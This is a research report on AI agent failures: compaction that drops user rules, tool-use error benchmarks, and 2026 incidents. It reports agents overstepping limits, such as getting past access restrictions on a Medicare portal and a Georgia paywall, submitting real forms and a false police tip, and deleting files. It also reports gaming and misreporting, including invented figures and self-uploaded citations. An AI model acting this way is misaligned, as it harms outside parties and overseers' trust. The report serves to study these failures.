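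Compacting an agent's history raised violations of organisational policies by 50 percentage points but violations of safety norms by only 6, because models learn in training to refuse requests such as disclosing a social security number. The instruction "peer-reviewed only" resembles an organisational policy. Many good searches include preprints, so a model that has lost the instruction has no other reason to leave them out.

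The model that writes the summary also affects how often an agent breaks organisational policies. GLM-5.1 broke them in 7% of runs when it worked from its own summaries, but in 53% when it worked from DeepSeek's. The agent matters too, because with the same DeepSeek summaries, DeepSeek broke the policies in 93% of runs and Claude in 33%. Chen's conclusion that the summariser, not the agent, drives the failure therefore goes a little too far. Still, a library that switches to a cheaper summarising model could cause its agent to break policies more often, even if the agent itself stays the same.

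Chen compared four ways of shortening the history. Keeping only the most recent messages led to violations in 38% of runs, a hierarchical summary in 36% and an ordinary summary in 26%. Keeping the oldest and newest messages and dropping the middle led to no violations. The test favored this last method because the rule always came at the start. The method would not protect a limit that the librarian added halfway through.

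The 30% figure reflects harsh conditions, because Chen deliberately kept the summaries very short. With a 300-word limit, 88% of rules survived and agents broke them in 7% of runs. With a 15-word limit, 23% survived and violations rose to 28%. Repeated compaction also increased violations, from zero to 78% over four rounds. A long literature search might have long summaries but many rounds, and neither study shows how the two effects would balance out.

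The problem also appeared in software that developers use to build real agents. With the summarising component of LangMem, a memory toolkit, DeepSeek broke the rule in 95% of 20 runs. GLM-5.1, which had a perfect record in the main test, broke it in 70%. However, all of these runs ended with a user asking for something forbidden. No test here covers the librarian's case, in which nobody asks for a preprint and the agent would have to apply the rule unprompted.

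### Losing the place in the task

When its history is shortened, an agent can lose track of its progress in the task as well as its rules. Min, Wu and colleagues studied this in August 2026 in *Towards Reliable Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents*, using AppWorld, a set of simulated apps that agents operate through tool calls. The agents can look up lost information again, so forgotten facts alone should do limited damage.

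The researchers took runs that had reached their last step and asked the model for its next action, ten times for each version of the history. The correct action was to stop. With the full history, the agent stopped 67% of the time. With a summary under the tightest length limit, it stopped 45% of the time. With the oldest messages deleted to reach the same length, it stopped 77% of the time.

Recent messages seem to show an agent how far it has got in its task, because a list of actions and results ends at the latest result. A summary mixes finished work with plans. Min and colleagues could not tell whether the summaries omitted progress, distorted it or stated it in a form the agent failed to use.

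They also restarted agents from 590 points where compaction had occurred, some with the summary and some with the recent history intact. Agents given the summary were about 11 percentage points more likely to fail on their first action, and they repeated more of their earlier tool calls.

The authors call the study preliminary. The clearest results come from one model, MiniMax-M3, and from context limits of a few thousand tokens, far smaller than most products allow. There is good evidence that compaction can cause this kind of confusion, but weak evidence about how often it does so in ordinary use.

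### The deleted emails

In February 2026 Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, reported that an agent had deleted emails from her inbox against her instructions. The agent ran on OpenClaw, an open-source assistant that people connect to their email and calendars. Hindustan Times' *Meta AI safety researcher recalls moment OpenClaw agent deleted her emails* quotes her instruction to suggest what to archive or delete and to do nothing until she approved. Yue attributed the deletions to compaction, the shortening of the agent's history. She wrote that her inbox was so large that it triggered a compaction, and "it lost my original instruction."

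Yue is a good source for what happened, and her explanation fits the experiments. But it is her own diagnosis, and the screenshots she posted of her conversation with the agent cannot establish what the summary contained. When she later asked whether the agent remembered the rule, it replied, "Yes, I remember. And I violated it." Her question had just repeated the rule, so the reply is poor evidence for or against her explanation.

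A lost instruction also doesn't explain why the agent kept going when Yue told it to stop. PC Gamer's *Meta AI safety director watched OpenClaw AI 'speedrun' deleting her inbox* reports another user's explanation that OpenClaw aborts its work when sent the single word "stop", which Yue had used only within longer messages. The article also acknowledges that the episode might not be real. Yue had earlier removed instructions telling the agent to be proactive, and according to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, she did not know whether she had missed some. Compaction is therefore a plausible cause of the first deletions, but it probably doesn't explain the whole incident.

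The same workflow had run well for weeks on a small test inbox. Yue's real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, so she had learned little about the risk from the trial. A library that tests a research agent on ten-minute questions could miss the same risk.

### Remedies

Keeping rules outside the summary is the remedy with the strongest evidence. In Chen's constraint pinning, the harness stores each rule separately and puts it back word for word after every compaction. This added about 47 tokens and reduced violations to zero for all seven models. The agents completed 99% of permitted requests, compared with 90% when the rule was left in an unshortened history, so pinning did not make them overcautious.

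An operator can protect a rule in much the same way by putting it in the system prompt, if the harness leaves that prompt intact. In a smaller test by Chen, compaction did not increase violations of rules in the system prompt, but it increased violations by 50 percentage points for rules in a user's message and by 45 for rules in a memory entry. A hospital could therefore put "licensed databases only" in the system prompt, but the librarian gives the "peer-reviewed only" rule in the chat, so that rule would need pinning.

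A "memory" feature does not guarantee that an agent's instructions survive. Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director* explains that OpenClaw's memory file survives compaction, whereas Chen's memory entries were part of the history that the harness shortened. It helps to ask a supplier whether the harness reloads the rules afterwards. Zahn and Chana kept their 20 decisions in an outside database and recovered all of them, but their system fetches an entry in response to a query, which an agent that has lost a rule may never make.

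Pinning works only for rules that someone can quote, so it would miss an unstated preference. The harness must also update the pinned text if the librarian later decides to allow preprints.

Checking the summary addresses a wider range of losses, including facts and plans. Chen and colleagues at Princeton let the agent continue from its full history while another process writes the summary. A judge model then compares the summary with the agent's next few steps and repairs it if those steps relied on something the summary left out. This raised accuracy over ordinary compaction by 1.3 to 4.6 percentage points in web-research tasks and by up to 8.8 points in coding tasks. Accuracy hardly changed when the researchers removed the judge, so the checking produced the gain.

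However, the check covers only about two steps of web research. Nearly all the compaction errors the researchers detected appeared within that span, but a rule can take longer to become relevant. If no preprint appears in the librarian's next two searches, the agent may have no reason to mention peer review, and the judge may approve a summary that omits the rule. Comparing the summary with the user's original messages as well would be sensible, though the study did not test this.

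Better instructions for the summariser can also help. Min and colleagues revised their summarising prompt by comparing summaries that led to many failed or repeated actions with summaries that led to few. With the revised prompt, MiniMax-M3 completed 77% of tasks, compared with 71% using OpenClaw's prompt and 86% without compaction. Kimi-K2.7-Code's score rose from 46% to 84.5%, slightly above its score without compaction. The researchers developed and tested the prompt on AppWorld, so it may help less elsewhere.

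Semenov and Dorofeev shorten an agent's history by removing parts of it instead of summarising it. The agent labels each stretch of work as exploration or action, and ordinary software removes the oldest finished actions first. The software never removes the user's messages, which should protect a rule stated in the chat, although Semenov and Dorofeev did not measure rule-breaking. One agent worked through 89 command-line tasks in a single session of 80 million tokens and solved about 68%, the same share as agents that started each task afresh. The tasks were independent, so the agent could succeed without remembering earlier ones.

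This method suits programming better than literature searching. A programming agent's edits remain in the files after the software removes them from the history, but much of a research agent's work is reading, which leaves no such record. When Semenov and Dorofeev cut the limit to about 50,000 tokens, the agent had to explore the same material again, and tasks took up to twice as long. A research agent would need to save its notes, including why it rejected a study, before the software removed the pages it had read.

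## How do agents misuse tools when nobody is attacking them?

Agents commonly misuse tools by answering without making a necessary tool call, filling in details the user never gave, or treating an incomplete result as complete. Most of the evidence comes from simulated tools and short tasks, so the measured rates of misuse may not hold for long research jobs. The tests do show the stage at which a call goes wrong, and the remedy depends on the stage.

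### From the decision to the result

The table follows a tool call in order, with an example of each error from a library catalogue.

| Error | Example |
|---|---|
| No call when one is needed | The agent tells a reader from memory that the library owns a book. |
| A call when none is needed | A reader asks what a systematic review is, and the agent searches three databases. |
| Wrong tool | The agent looks for a journal article in an index of printed books. |
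| Wrong or invented argument (a value in the call) | A reader asks for a textbook, and the agent makes up the edition. |
| Repeated call | The agent runs an identical search five times after it finds nothing. |
| Poor recovery | A database times out once, and the agent never tries it again. |
| Ignored result | The catalogue lists a book as on loan, and the agent reports it as available. |
| Invented result | The catalogue returns a title and author, and the agent adds an abstract of its own. |

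*ToolCritic* (Hamad, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes "premature invocation", in which an assistant calls a tool before it has the necessary details from the user. This error can cause another, because the assistant may then have to guess the details.

Earlier classifications looked mainly at the tool call itself. ToolScan, a 2024 taxonomy summarised in *Beyond the Leaderboard*, lists seven errors, including missing calls, repeated calls, non-existent tools and arguments of the wrong type. In 2025 Huang, Fang and colleagues, in *CRITICTOOL*, added failures in the agent's environment, such as time-outs, which could lead the agent to retry endlessly. They found that GPT-4o recovered from 17% to 54% of errors, depending on the set of tasks, though these rates are now mainly of historical interest because the model is long out of date. Hamad and colleagues' eight types also cover what the assistant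 tells the user, such as when it confirms an action it never took.

All of these errors can happen without an attacker. But text in a retrieved page can also steer an agent's tool use, and security guidance counts that as tool misuse.

### A thousand questions with traps

Soni's ToolFailBench, from July 2026, tests whether a model calls a tool and what it does with the result. Its 1,000 questions are divided equally among finance, medicine, law, cybersecurity and real estate. Of these, 750 need a tool, such as a search of case law or a drug reference. The other 250 are control tasks that a model should answer directly, such as explaining how a kind of investment works.

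For questions that need a tool, the simulated tool is set up to return a value that differs from the one the model probably learned in training. If the tool returns a share price of $247.83 and the model's training data suggest about $180, an answer of $180 shows that the model did not use the tool's result.

A program and two AI judges vote on how to label each answer, for example as correct or as one of the four tool errors in the table below. The main score, the clean tool-use rate, is the share of the 750 questions on which the model called the right tool and faithfully reported the tool's result.

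Grok-4.3 had the highest rate of the 19 models, 86.33%, though its lead over the runner-up was small enough to be due to chance. The average was 75%. The table shows seven of the models.

| Model | Clean use | Skipped the tool | Ignored the result | Added invented data | Needless calls on control tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-4.3 | 86.3% | 11.8% | 1.7% | 0.1% | 0.8% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 79.3% | 19.9% | 0.7% | 0.1% | 0% |
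| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 79.3% | 15.6% | 4.4% | 0.7% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 79.0% | 18.6% | 2.0% | 0.4% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 65.3% | 28.5% | 5.1% | 1.1% | 0% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 62.6% | 24.2% | 11.2% | 2.0% | 77.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 47.3% | 20.6% | 30.4% | 1.6% | 98.4% |

Skipping the tool was the most common failure for every model except Llama-3.1-8B. This is a problem for information services because an answer from memory can look just like one from a search.

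Two models with the same clean-use rate can fail in different ways, because the rate counts only the runs that went right. Qwen3.6-27B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both scored 79.3%. Nearly all of Qwen's failures were skipped tool calls, so an operator could prevent many of them by requiring a search before every answer. About a quarter of Claude's failures came after it had made the right call, which this rule would not prevent.

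The rate also leaves out the control tasks, so calling a tool every time does not lower a model's score. Llama-3.1-70B scores close to Qwen2.5-7B, but it answered only 9% of the control tasks correctly, compared with 95% for Qwen2.5-7B. Size does not explain the needless calls, since Qwen2.5-72B is about as large as Llama-3.1-70B and made none.

The traps make the test stricter than everyday work, where a sensible agent might doubt a surprising value because it sometimes means that a tool is faulty. Soni's finance instructions allow for this by letting the model flag an odd value after reporting it, but not replace it. Models ignored results far more often in finance than in cybersecurity (medians of 12.2% and 0.7%, by the program's labels alone). Soni warns that the difference may reflect how memorable the trap values were.

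Soni left two small models out of the ranking because they never made a working tool call. Some of their answers still cited a tool as the source of a plausible figure. A reader therefore can't take "according to the catalogue" as proof that the agent searched the catalogue.

The harness can cause this kind of error too. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) examined 469 wrong runs in which commercial models had made no tool call. In 462, the model had written the call and a final answer in the same piece of text. The harness accepted the answer and ended the run before the tool could start, so the answer gave the result the model expected. One Qwen model called tools in 61% of runs with this harness and in 93.5% with the model's built-in format for tool calls. A supplier's choice of harness may matter as much as its choice of model.

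### Too cautious or too eager

Soni's questions contain everything the model needs, unlike many questions at a reference desk. In *Benchmarking LLM Tool-Use in the Wild*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested models on messier requests. Their benchmark, WildToolBench, has 256 conversations with four tasks each. A task may require one tool, several tools, no tool, or a question to the user. Later tasks often depend on earlier details. AI models drafted the conversations from patterns in real user logs, and human experts corrected them.

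None of the 57 models completed all four tasks in more than 15% of conversations, though the best model, Gemini 2.0 Thinking, completed 61% of individual tasks. If its successes were independent, it would complete all four about 14% of the time (0.61⁴ ≈ 0.14), which is very close to its actual result.

The models struggled to recognize when they needed to ask a question. Gemini 2.0 Thinking handled 95% of the tasks that needed no tool but only 52% of those that called for a question. Grok-4 handled 34% of the tasks that called for a question, and GPT-5 handled 32%.

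Yu and colleagues distinguish cautious models, which tend to refuse tasks, from eager ones, which tend to choose the wrong tool. They report these errors as shares of each model's own mistakes, so a model that makes few mistakes can seem to refuse often. The contrast is still clear when the shares are converted into numbers of tasks. Of 1,024 tasks, Gemini 2.0 Thinking refused about 98 and chose the wrong tool in about 32, while Grok-4 refused about 19 and chose the wrong tool in about 123. The wrong-tool counts may also include calls made without necessary information, because the paper labels that category in two ways.

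Gemini, the more cautious model, scored only about three points below Grok-4 on tasks that needed one tool, but 19 points above it where the model should have asked a question. Two models are too few to establish a general rule, but the comparison supports caution in a library or clinic. Readers can rephrase a request that an agent refuses, but they may never find out that it searched the wrong database.

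Models also tended to repeat their previous kind of response. After using a tool for one task, they were more likely to use one for the next. Accuracy fell by as much as 30% when the type of task changed more often. The trading agents that imitated their own past decisions behaved similarly. The newest models in WildToolBench date from 2025, so its scores probably understate what current agents can do.

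### Why agents guess instead of asking

*EVA-Bench* (2026), a test of voice assistants, defines an invented argument as any value not traceable to the user or an earlier tool result. This includes placeholders such as "UNKNOWN". A call with an invented argument may still work, since a guessed booking number can happen to exist.

In an example from *Exploring Agentic Tool-Calling Decisions via Uncertainty-Aligned Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a user asked an assistant to add a company's shares to a watchlist but didn't name the company. The assistant assumed Apple and added it. When the user then specified Zeta Corp, the assistant added that too but left Apple on the list. A library agent could similarly reserve the wrong edition of a textbook and leave the reservation in place after the reader corrected it.

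A common explanation is that language models learn by predicting plausible text, so they tend to fill an empty field in a tool call with a plausible value. *Beyond the Leaderboard* reports this explanation from a 2024 study of unclear instructions, but cites no experiment that isolates the cause.

Models that all learn by prediction behave differently, so prediction cannot be the whole explanation. In *AgentHabit*, Song, Yang and colleagues (2026) had 18 recent models carry out each of 86 everyday tasks three times with a simulated user. Models from Qwen and Google often filled in missing details without asking or saying so. GPT and Claude models, apart from the smaller ones, tended to state their assumptions. Later training probably accounts for some of this difference. In the watchlist case, an agent trained to take account of uncertainty asked for the company's name before acting.

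When an agent gives advice, stating an assumption is often enough, because a reader who sees "I assumed you wanted studies in English" can object. Stating it is less useful when the agent has already ordered an article or sent a form, because the reader learns of the assumption only after the action.

### When a call fails

An agent can reasonably respond to a failed tool call in three ways, depending on the cause. It should repeat the search if a database is briefly unavailable, correct the date if the error names an invalid one, and stop and tell the reader if the library has no access to the database. Woo, Conde and Reviriego (2026) found in *Same Error, Different Recovery* that models often fail to choose even the easiest of these responses. After a temporary error, five of six open models repeated the call in at most 37% of cases, and one of the five never did.

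Other agents repeat tool calls too often. Woo and colleagues cite a test in which up to 22.2% of runs contained at least three consecutive calls to the same tool. Some of those calls may have been sensible, since a good searcher tries several terms in one database. Identical calls are harder to justify and can do damage. If an order for an article times out after the supplier has accepted it, an agent that repeats the order could buy the article twice.

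Sigdel and Baral (2026), in *ToolMisuseBench*, set out to measure recovery when an agent can't keep trying forever. Their April 2026 benchmark has 6,800 tasks in databases, document retrieval, files and scheduling, with limits on steps, calls and retries. The simulated tools fail in repeatable ways, including time-outs, refused access, limits on the rate of requests and changes to the format a tool accepts. The score is

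S(k) = tasks completed with no more than k tool calls ÷ all tasks

An agent that needs 20 calls for a task gets no credit for it at k = 8. If an agent only needs more attempts, its score should rise with k.

Sigdel and Baral tested three agents on 1,000 of the tasks, and each completed 25% whether the limit was 4, 8, 16 or 32 calls. The two agents that could repair faulty arguments recovered from about half of the time-outs, while the simplest agent recovered from none. But all three completed about half of the tasks with time-outs, so the agents that recovered more often did not finish more of these tasks.

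All three agents tested in ToolMisuseBench were scripted programs, not language models, so the benchmark provides a way to measure recovery but no evidence yet about how well AI agents recover. The scripted agents completed none of the tasks in which the tool refused access. This isn't necessarily a fault, because stopping and reporting the refusal may be the right response.

### Results that look complete

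An agent is more likely to invent a result when the failure is hard to see. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* tested four models with nine kinds of fault on real files, databases and a local web server. When the tool refused permission, 78% of runs ended with the agent reporting failure or giving no result, and 15% ended with an invented answer. When the tool returned only part of the data without a warning, 38% of runs ended with an invented answer.

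In one run, a tool returned half the rows of a sales table. The agent added them correctly but did not check whether the table was complete, so it reported total revenue of $32,000 instead of $48,750. A literature search could go wrong in the same way if a database returned the first 50 of 120 records and the agent reported that only 50 studies exist.

DeepSeek-V4 invented answers least often overall, in 5.5% of runs with a fault, but it did so in 27% of those with partial data. Claude Haiku 4.5 recovered almost as often as DeepSeek but invented answers in 19% of runs. A buyer who compares only the share of correct answers would miss that difference.

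In *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) tested tool failure separately from warnings about it. They asked models, mainly Gemini 2.5 Flash, for values such as a patient's latest blood result, and made sure the tool never returned a usable one. They counted a response as dishonest if it gave an unsupported value, or if it declined and blamed a rule or limit that didn't exist.

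With a typical operator's prompt, 14.1% of responses were dishonest. None were dishonest when the tool reported an error, but 45.3% were when it reported success with the value blacked out. When the tool's output was cut off before the value, only 3.5% were dishonest. This fits the sales-table result, because a missing value is easy to notice, while a partial table can look complete.

### Clearer tools, clearer errors and outside checks

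A tool's description affects whether a model chooses it. *From Docs to Descriptions* (2026) argues that poor descriptions lead agents to choose the wrong tool because models rely on descriptions to decide. *Which Metadata Matters for LLM Tool Selection in MCP?* (2026) had five models choose among similar tools with varied metadata. The schema, the formal list of fields a tool accepts, had the largest effect. Models favoured tools with separate fields and descriptions that explained those fields, while names mattered less. The order in which the tools were listed also influenced the choice.

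Tay's agent kept passing over the library's own Primo search, possibly because of details like these, though nobody has tested that. A library that wants agents to use its catalogue could give author, title and year separate fields and explain what belongs in each. But the study only measured which tool a model picked and didn't run the tools, so it can't show that better descriptions lead to better answers.

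A strict schema mainly prevents malformed calls. *Schema First Tool APIs for LLM Agents* (Sigdel and Baral, 2026) reports a small pilot in which schemas reduced calls in the wrong format but not calls with the wrong meaning. A catalogue can reject "last spring" as a date, but it will accept 2015 from an agent that should have entered 2020. The evidence is weak because the pilot used one local model, which completed no task under any condition.

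Stronger evidence supports clearer failure messages. Sethi and colleagues added one sentence to the prompt, requiring the model to state whether the retrieval had succeeded or failed before answering. Dishonest responses fell from 14.1% to 0.87%. Responses improved on 92 of the 688 test items and got worse on one. The sentence seems to work because it gives the model an acceptable alternative to answering. None of the nine widely used agent frameworks they checked included instructions for what the model should do when a tool fails. An operator could easily add such a sentence.

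Changes on the tool's side can also help. *Outcome Monitors* (2026) describes software that checks each result and attaches a notice describing what is wrong, while keeping the original data. Woo and colleagues report that these notices raised success on a test of faulty tools from 10.9% to 28.1% across four models. Their own method repeats the error and a suggested response in a new message after the failed call. On the same test, it raised success after visible errors by 14.2 percentage points for small models and 10.5 for larger ones, but it made no measurable difference on another test that included silently corrupted data.

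Advice can also make an agent less likely to succeed. *AgentFaultBench* (Gupta, 2026) had agents file reports in a working copy of GitLab, a system for managing software projects, and made some of their calls fail. When an agent tried to finish too early, it received either detailed recovery advice or a neutral message inviting it to take another turn. GPT-4o mini succeeded 8.3 percentage points less often with the advice than with the neutral message. Two other models showed no clear difference, but in a separate experiment the advice lowered the success rate of the much newer GPT-6.1 Sol by 7.9 points.

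In all 20 cases where GPT-4o mini failed with the advice but succeeded with the neutral message, it had hit a temporary limit on requests. It still had its tools but made no further call and reported the task as incomplete. The advice had ended with an instruction to do this if a step remained blocked. Gupta could not establish that this line was the cause, but an agent might plausibly mistake a five-second wait for a permanent block. A revised version, which also told the agent what had already happened, led to the correct final state in 161 of 192 runs, compared with 142 for neutral feedback. Operators should therefore test their recovery instructions.

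Hamad and colleagues found that asking a model to check its own tool use did not help in customer-service conversations and could make results worse. They also trained a separate model to catch errors, using 3,600 conversations, half of which contained a deliberate error. This model improved tool use by up to 13%. On test conversations, it caught about 90% of errors, but about one in five of its warnings was false.

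Ordinary software can do some of this checking more reliably. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* began with a monitor that used a language model to judge whether an answer was invented. Of its 118 rejections, 46 were of wrong answers and 39 of correct ones. The researchers replaced most of this judgement with code that checks whether the answer's main values appear in the tool results and recalculates totals. A rejected agent could revise its answer once. Together with a stronger model that monitored the agent for problems after an error, these changes raised correct answers from 45.6% to 56.3% and cut invented ones from 17.3% to 10.8%. However, the supervision added an average of 6.4 model calls to a run of about 11 steps.

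This kind of code can only compare an answer with what the tool returned. It would accept the $32,000 total because the rows the agent received add up to that amount. It could catch the error only if the database also reported how many rows it holds.

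## What have agents done beyond their instructions on real systems?

In 2026, agents given ordinary information work entered non-public parts of a government data service, took data that a US state charges for, submitted a real government form, sent the police a false tip and deleted a professor's teaching files. The known harm was small. Only the deletion affected an outside customer using a commercial product. The other four happened in AI companies' own tests and internal work. It is unclear how many similar tasks ended without trouble.

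### Working around an obstacle

In June, OpenAI ran an internal test in which an agent had to research public medical spending in Australia. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses documents tabled in the Australian parliament to reconstruct what happened. Early on 19 June, Australian time, the agent tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then turned to a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance programme, where it got past restrictions and retrieved both public and non-public data. It also read parts of internal program files and wrote a small test file to the server. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models.

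The non-public material included aggregate statistics and internal file names, according to IT Pro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records. The government's systems did not detect the intrusion. OpenAI found it by 12 August, in a review of past runs, but waited until 10 September to report it, in an email to an inbox meant for tip-offs from the public. Staff at Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, first saw the message a day and a half later.

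Anthropic's Georgia case happened during real work rather than a test. A Claude model was helping with an internal statistics project that used aggregate voter counts, which the state provides for a fee. (Outlets differ on whether the figures counted voters or votes.) The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Paywall To Pull Georgia Vote-Count Data Without Authorisation* reports that the model got around the paywall without anyone asking it to. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* doesn't name the state, but it describes what appears to be the same episode and attributes it to a company researcher's use of Claude Mythos 5.

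The state's direct loss seems to have been an unpaid fee. Anthropic and a Georgia official said the model never reached the voter registration system. Anthropic told the state and the White House about three weeks before the public found out, according to The New Republic's *Claude Spontaneously Accesses Key Swing State's Voter Data*.

Anthropic probably found the Georgia case in a review of past transcripts that it began in July. The review started with cybersecurity tests and later expanded to include web-search tests and staff use, according to ITmedia's Japanese report *「警察に虚偽情報を送信」 Claudeが“軽微な違反”をやりたい放題*.

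The company also disclosed a test in which an unreleased model had to fill in a practice copy of a government form. When the copy failed to load, or the model closed it by accident, the model went to the real website and submitted the real form. Mint's *Anthropic's AI agents go rogue* reports that this happened several times in the same test. Anthropic judged the effects of all these cases minimal but did not name the agency, so outsiders can't check what happened to the forms.

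Anthropic calls this kind of failure "persistence", in which Claude "works around a restriction instead of stopping". Two OpenAI cases in IT-Online's *OpenAI discloses new agent issues, sets up reporting framework* (2026) show how persistence can affect a research answer. A model researching a routine question about earnings in a California county used an access key without authorisation but still couldn't get the figures. It then made up figures and presented them as data from the requested source.

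Another model correctly worked out which lakes exceeded a certain size, but its instructions required it to cite a web page, so it uploaded its own file to the internet and cited that. Anyone who followed the citation would have found the same answer on a page the agent itself had uploaded.

Training may encourage agents to persist after a refusal. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) describes an internal OpenAI model that downloaded 24 years of hospital-bed data from a government website after the site had refused its request. The model's written reasoning raised doubts several times about whether its actions were ethical, but it went ahead. An AI grader marked some of the resulting answers correct. Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist quoted in the article, argues that cheating becomes more likely when a grader fails to notice it and rewards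 the answer. He was discussing a different incident, in which OpenAI agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face's systems, so his explanation is plausible here but unproven.

Persistence also occurs in everyday use. Australia's signals intelligence and cybersecurity agency issued a notice about an assistant that booked gym classes further ahead than the gym allowed (ASD, 2026). The assistant also removed another customer from a waiting list and could not undo the removal.

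### Misreading what the task allowed

On 18 July, in another Anthropic test, Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing example tasks for randomly chosen web pages and carrying them out. One page was about an unsolved homicide in Philadelphia and had a form for tips. The model submitted a tip saying that it recalled seeing someone "matching the description" near a street named on the page, although the page described no suspect.

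The false tip did little harm because it was marked as spam and never reached investigators. Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic’s Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia crime website* (2026) reports that Philadelphia police didn't know about it until Anthropic contacted them in October. Anthropic had found the submission only on 28 September, and the police called the delay unacceptable.

The model's instructions ruled out creating accounts and submitting anything destructive, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites and fake police tip*, but did not forbid submitting forms. Anthropic interprets the transcript as showing that the model was producing sample content and not trying to deceive anyone. That fits the task, though the company also warns that a model's own explanations do not reliably reveal its motives, according to a Russian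 news report, *Anthropic рассказала как ИИ-агент отправлял ложные доносы в полицию* (2026).

These instructions depended on the reader knowing, as most people would, that a sample entry does not belong in a murder inquiry. Similarly, a library that asks an agent to test its enquiry forms could find invented enquiries in the real queue.

Users can also misjudge the scope of a task. In September, Meta's Muse agent accepted a $600 offer for reviewer Matt Robb's keyboard and gave the buyer Robb's pickup address. Robb had expected Muse to ask him first, but he had chosen "Always" when it requested permission, according to a separate Mint article.

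### A plain mistake

William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, asked Claude to update the page numbers in an old set of lecture notes and went to lunch. When he returned, he found a message saying that Claude had deleted his current syllabus and a year of notes "by accident". The agent had found one wrong page reference but had not corrected it. Baude's files were still in Dropbox, so the loss was temporary, according to Tom's Hardware's *Rogue Claude AI tasked with renumbering pages*.

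The deletion happened during ordinary use, and the agent reported it. If it had reported only the page check, Baude might not have noticed the loss until he next needed the files. The agent later blamed its own "carelessness", which doesn't explain the error. Without the trajectory, nobody can tell whether it chose the wrong folder, ran a faulty command or misread the result of an earlier step.

A second form case at Anthropic also looks like a plain mistake. The company told Claude Haiku 4.5 to fill in a form and stop before the final submission. The model submitted it several times, apparently because it expected another confirmation page. The agency receiving the form would see no difference between this case and the one with the practice copy, but they need different remedies. A button clearly labelled "final submission" might have stopped Haiku, but probably not a model that searched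 for the real form after losing the practice one.

### Objective drift or tool misuse?

The table applies this report's definitions to the five main cases.

| Case | Setting | Objective drift? | Tool misuse? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare portal | Internal test | Yes, if the task was limited to public data | Yes, unauthorised access |
| Georgia counts | Company's own work | Yes, if the task ruled out data sold for a fee | Yes, unauthorised access |
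| Practice form | Internal test | Yes, the model dropped the limit to a practice copy | Yes, unauthorised submission |
| Philadelphia tip | Internal test | No, the model broke no stated limit | Yes, invented content in a real form |
| Lecture notes | Ordinary use | No sign of it | Yes, wrong deletion |

All five cases involve tool misuse in the broad sense, so the label does little to distinguish them. Li and colleagues define it more narrowly, as an error in carrying out a reasonable plan, and the lecture notes case fits that definition best. In the Medicare and Georgia cases, the tools worked as the agent's plan required, and the fault was in the plan.

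Unlike the simulated fund managers, none of these agents replaced its goal with another. The Medicare agent looked for spending figures throughout, so a monitor that checked only whether it was still working on its question would have detected no problem. The monitor would also have to check whether the agent stayed within its limits. The same is true of Voroshilov's simulated office, where an agent short of eligible contacts searched beyond the permitted group.

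The categories are hardest to tell apart when nobody has written the limit down. A researcher who asks for voter statistics may not think to forbid going around a paywall, though most people would treat a refused request or a price as a limit anyway. The Georgia case is objective drift if unwritten limits count, and otherwise an unauthorised tool call in pursuit of an unchanged goal. An operator can avoid this ambiguity by stating which sources an agent may use and what it should do when one of them refuses access.

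### Who reports incidents?

*Documented AI Agent Incidents*, kept by the non-profit research organisation METR, is the largest public collection described here. It lists 44 cases in which agents took steps clearly against the user's intention. Of these, 18 come from METR's own tests of what models can do, 24 from public documents, and two from companies that shared them anonymously.

Of the 24 public cases, 21 come from Anthropic's system cards (its reports on new models) and three from an OpenAI blog post. A company that publishes more detail will supply more entries, so these counts don't show that Claude misbehaves more often than OpenAI's models. METR also selected its own 18 cases, choosing the ones it thought most interesting from more than 100 solutions that involved cheating.

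The collection covers only deliberate actions, so it would exclude Baude's deleted notes and might exclude the Philadelphia tip. A library that used the collection to judge the risk to its files would miss the most ordinary kind of accident.

Although 25 of the incidents in METR's collection combined overreach with deception, no agent took effective steps to disable monitoring or erase the evidence, so routine monitoring could have caught every case. But an agent that did erase the evidence would be the least likely to appear in the collection. METR says it cannot rule out much more severe incidents that companies missed or did not disclose.

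OpenAI had published 19 cases by mid-October. It prioritises new mechanisms, meaningful changes in known behavior and findings that challenge assumptions about safety. This policy is sensible for informing other researchers, but it makes repeat examples of familiar failures less likely to be published. Meanwhile, the company had notified more than 100 organisations its models might have affected, according to Tom's Guide's *AI agents are going rogue*.

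OpenAI has warned that its reports are not comprehensive and should not be used to judge how often misalignment occurs. Global News' *OpenAI reports 6 more AI “misalignment” incidents after Hugging Face breach* reports that the company acknowledged some incidents only after outsiders had made them public.

Reports from ordinary use have a different bias, because they tend to come from people like Baude and Robb, who had audiences and a clear loss or surprise to describe. A student whose agent quietly overwrites a reading list may never notice, and would have little reason to tell anyone except the library.

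Changes in the number of reports will also be hard to interpret. OpenAI and Anthropic have disconnected their internal tests from the live internet, so they may report fewer cases even if their models behave no better. The US government now requires AI companies to notify the organisations affected, which could increase the number of reports.

### How many tasks, and how many could do harm?

An incident rate requires a count of the tasks in which something could have gone wrong. OpenAI's review covered "billions" of test and training runs. Dividing the 19 published cases by that number would not give a meaningful rate, because the published cases are a selection and many of the runs may have given the agent no access to an outside system.

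McKerchar reports in *When AI doesn't know the target is real* that Anthropic searched 141,006 runs in which a model could conceivably have reached the internet and found three break-ins, or about one in 47,000. These runs were cybersecurity tests, not research tasks. *Anthropic Missed Fourth Claude Network Breakout*, from PYMNTS, reports that Anthropic later found a fourth incident that its AI-assisted search had missed. The rate could be much higher among runs that actually had internet access, since the 141,006 include any run where access was conceivable.

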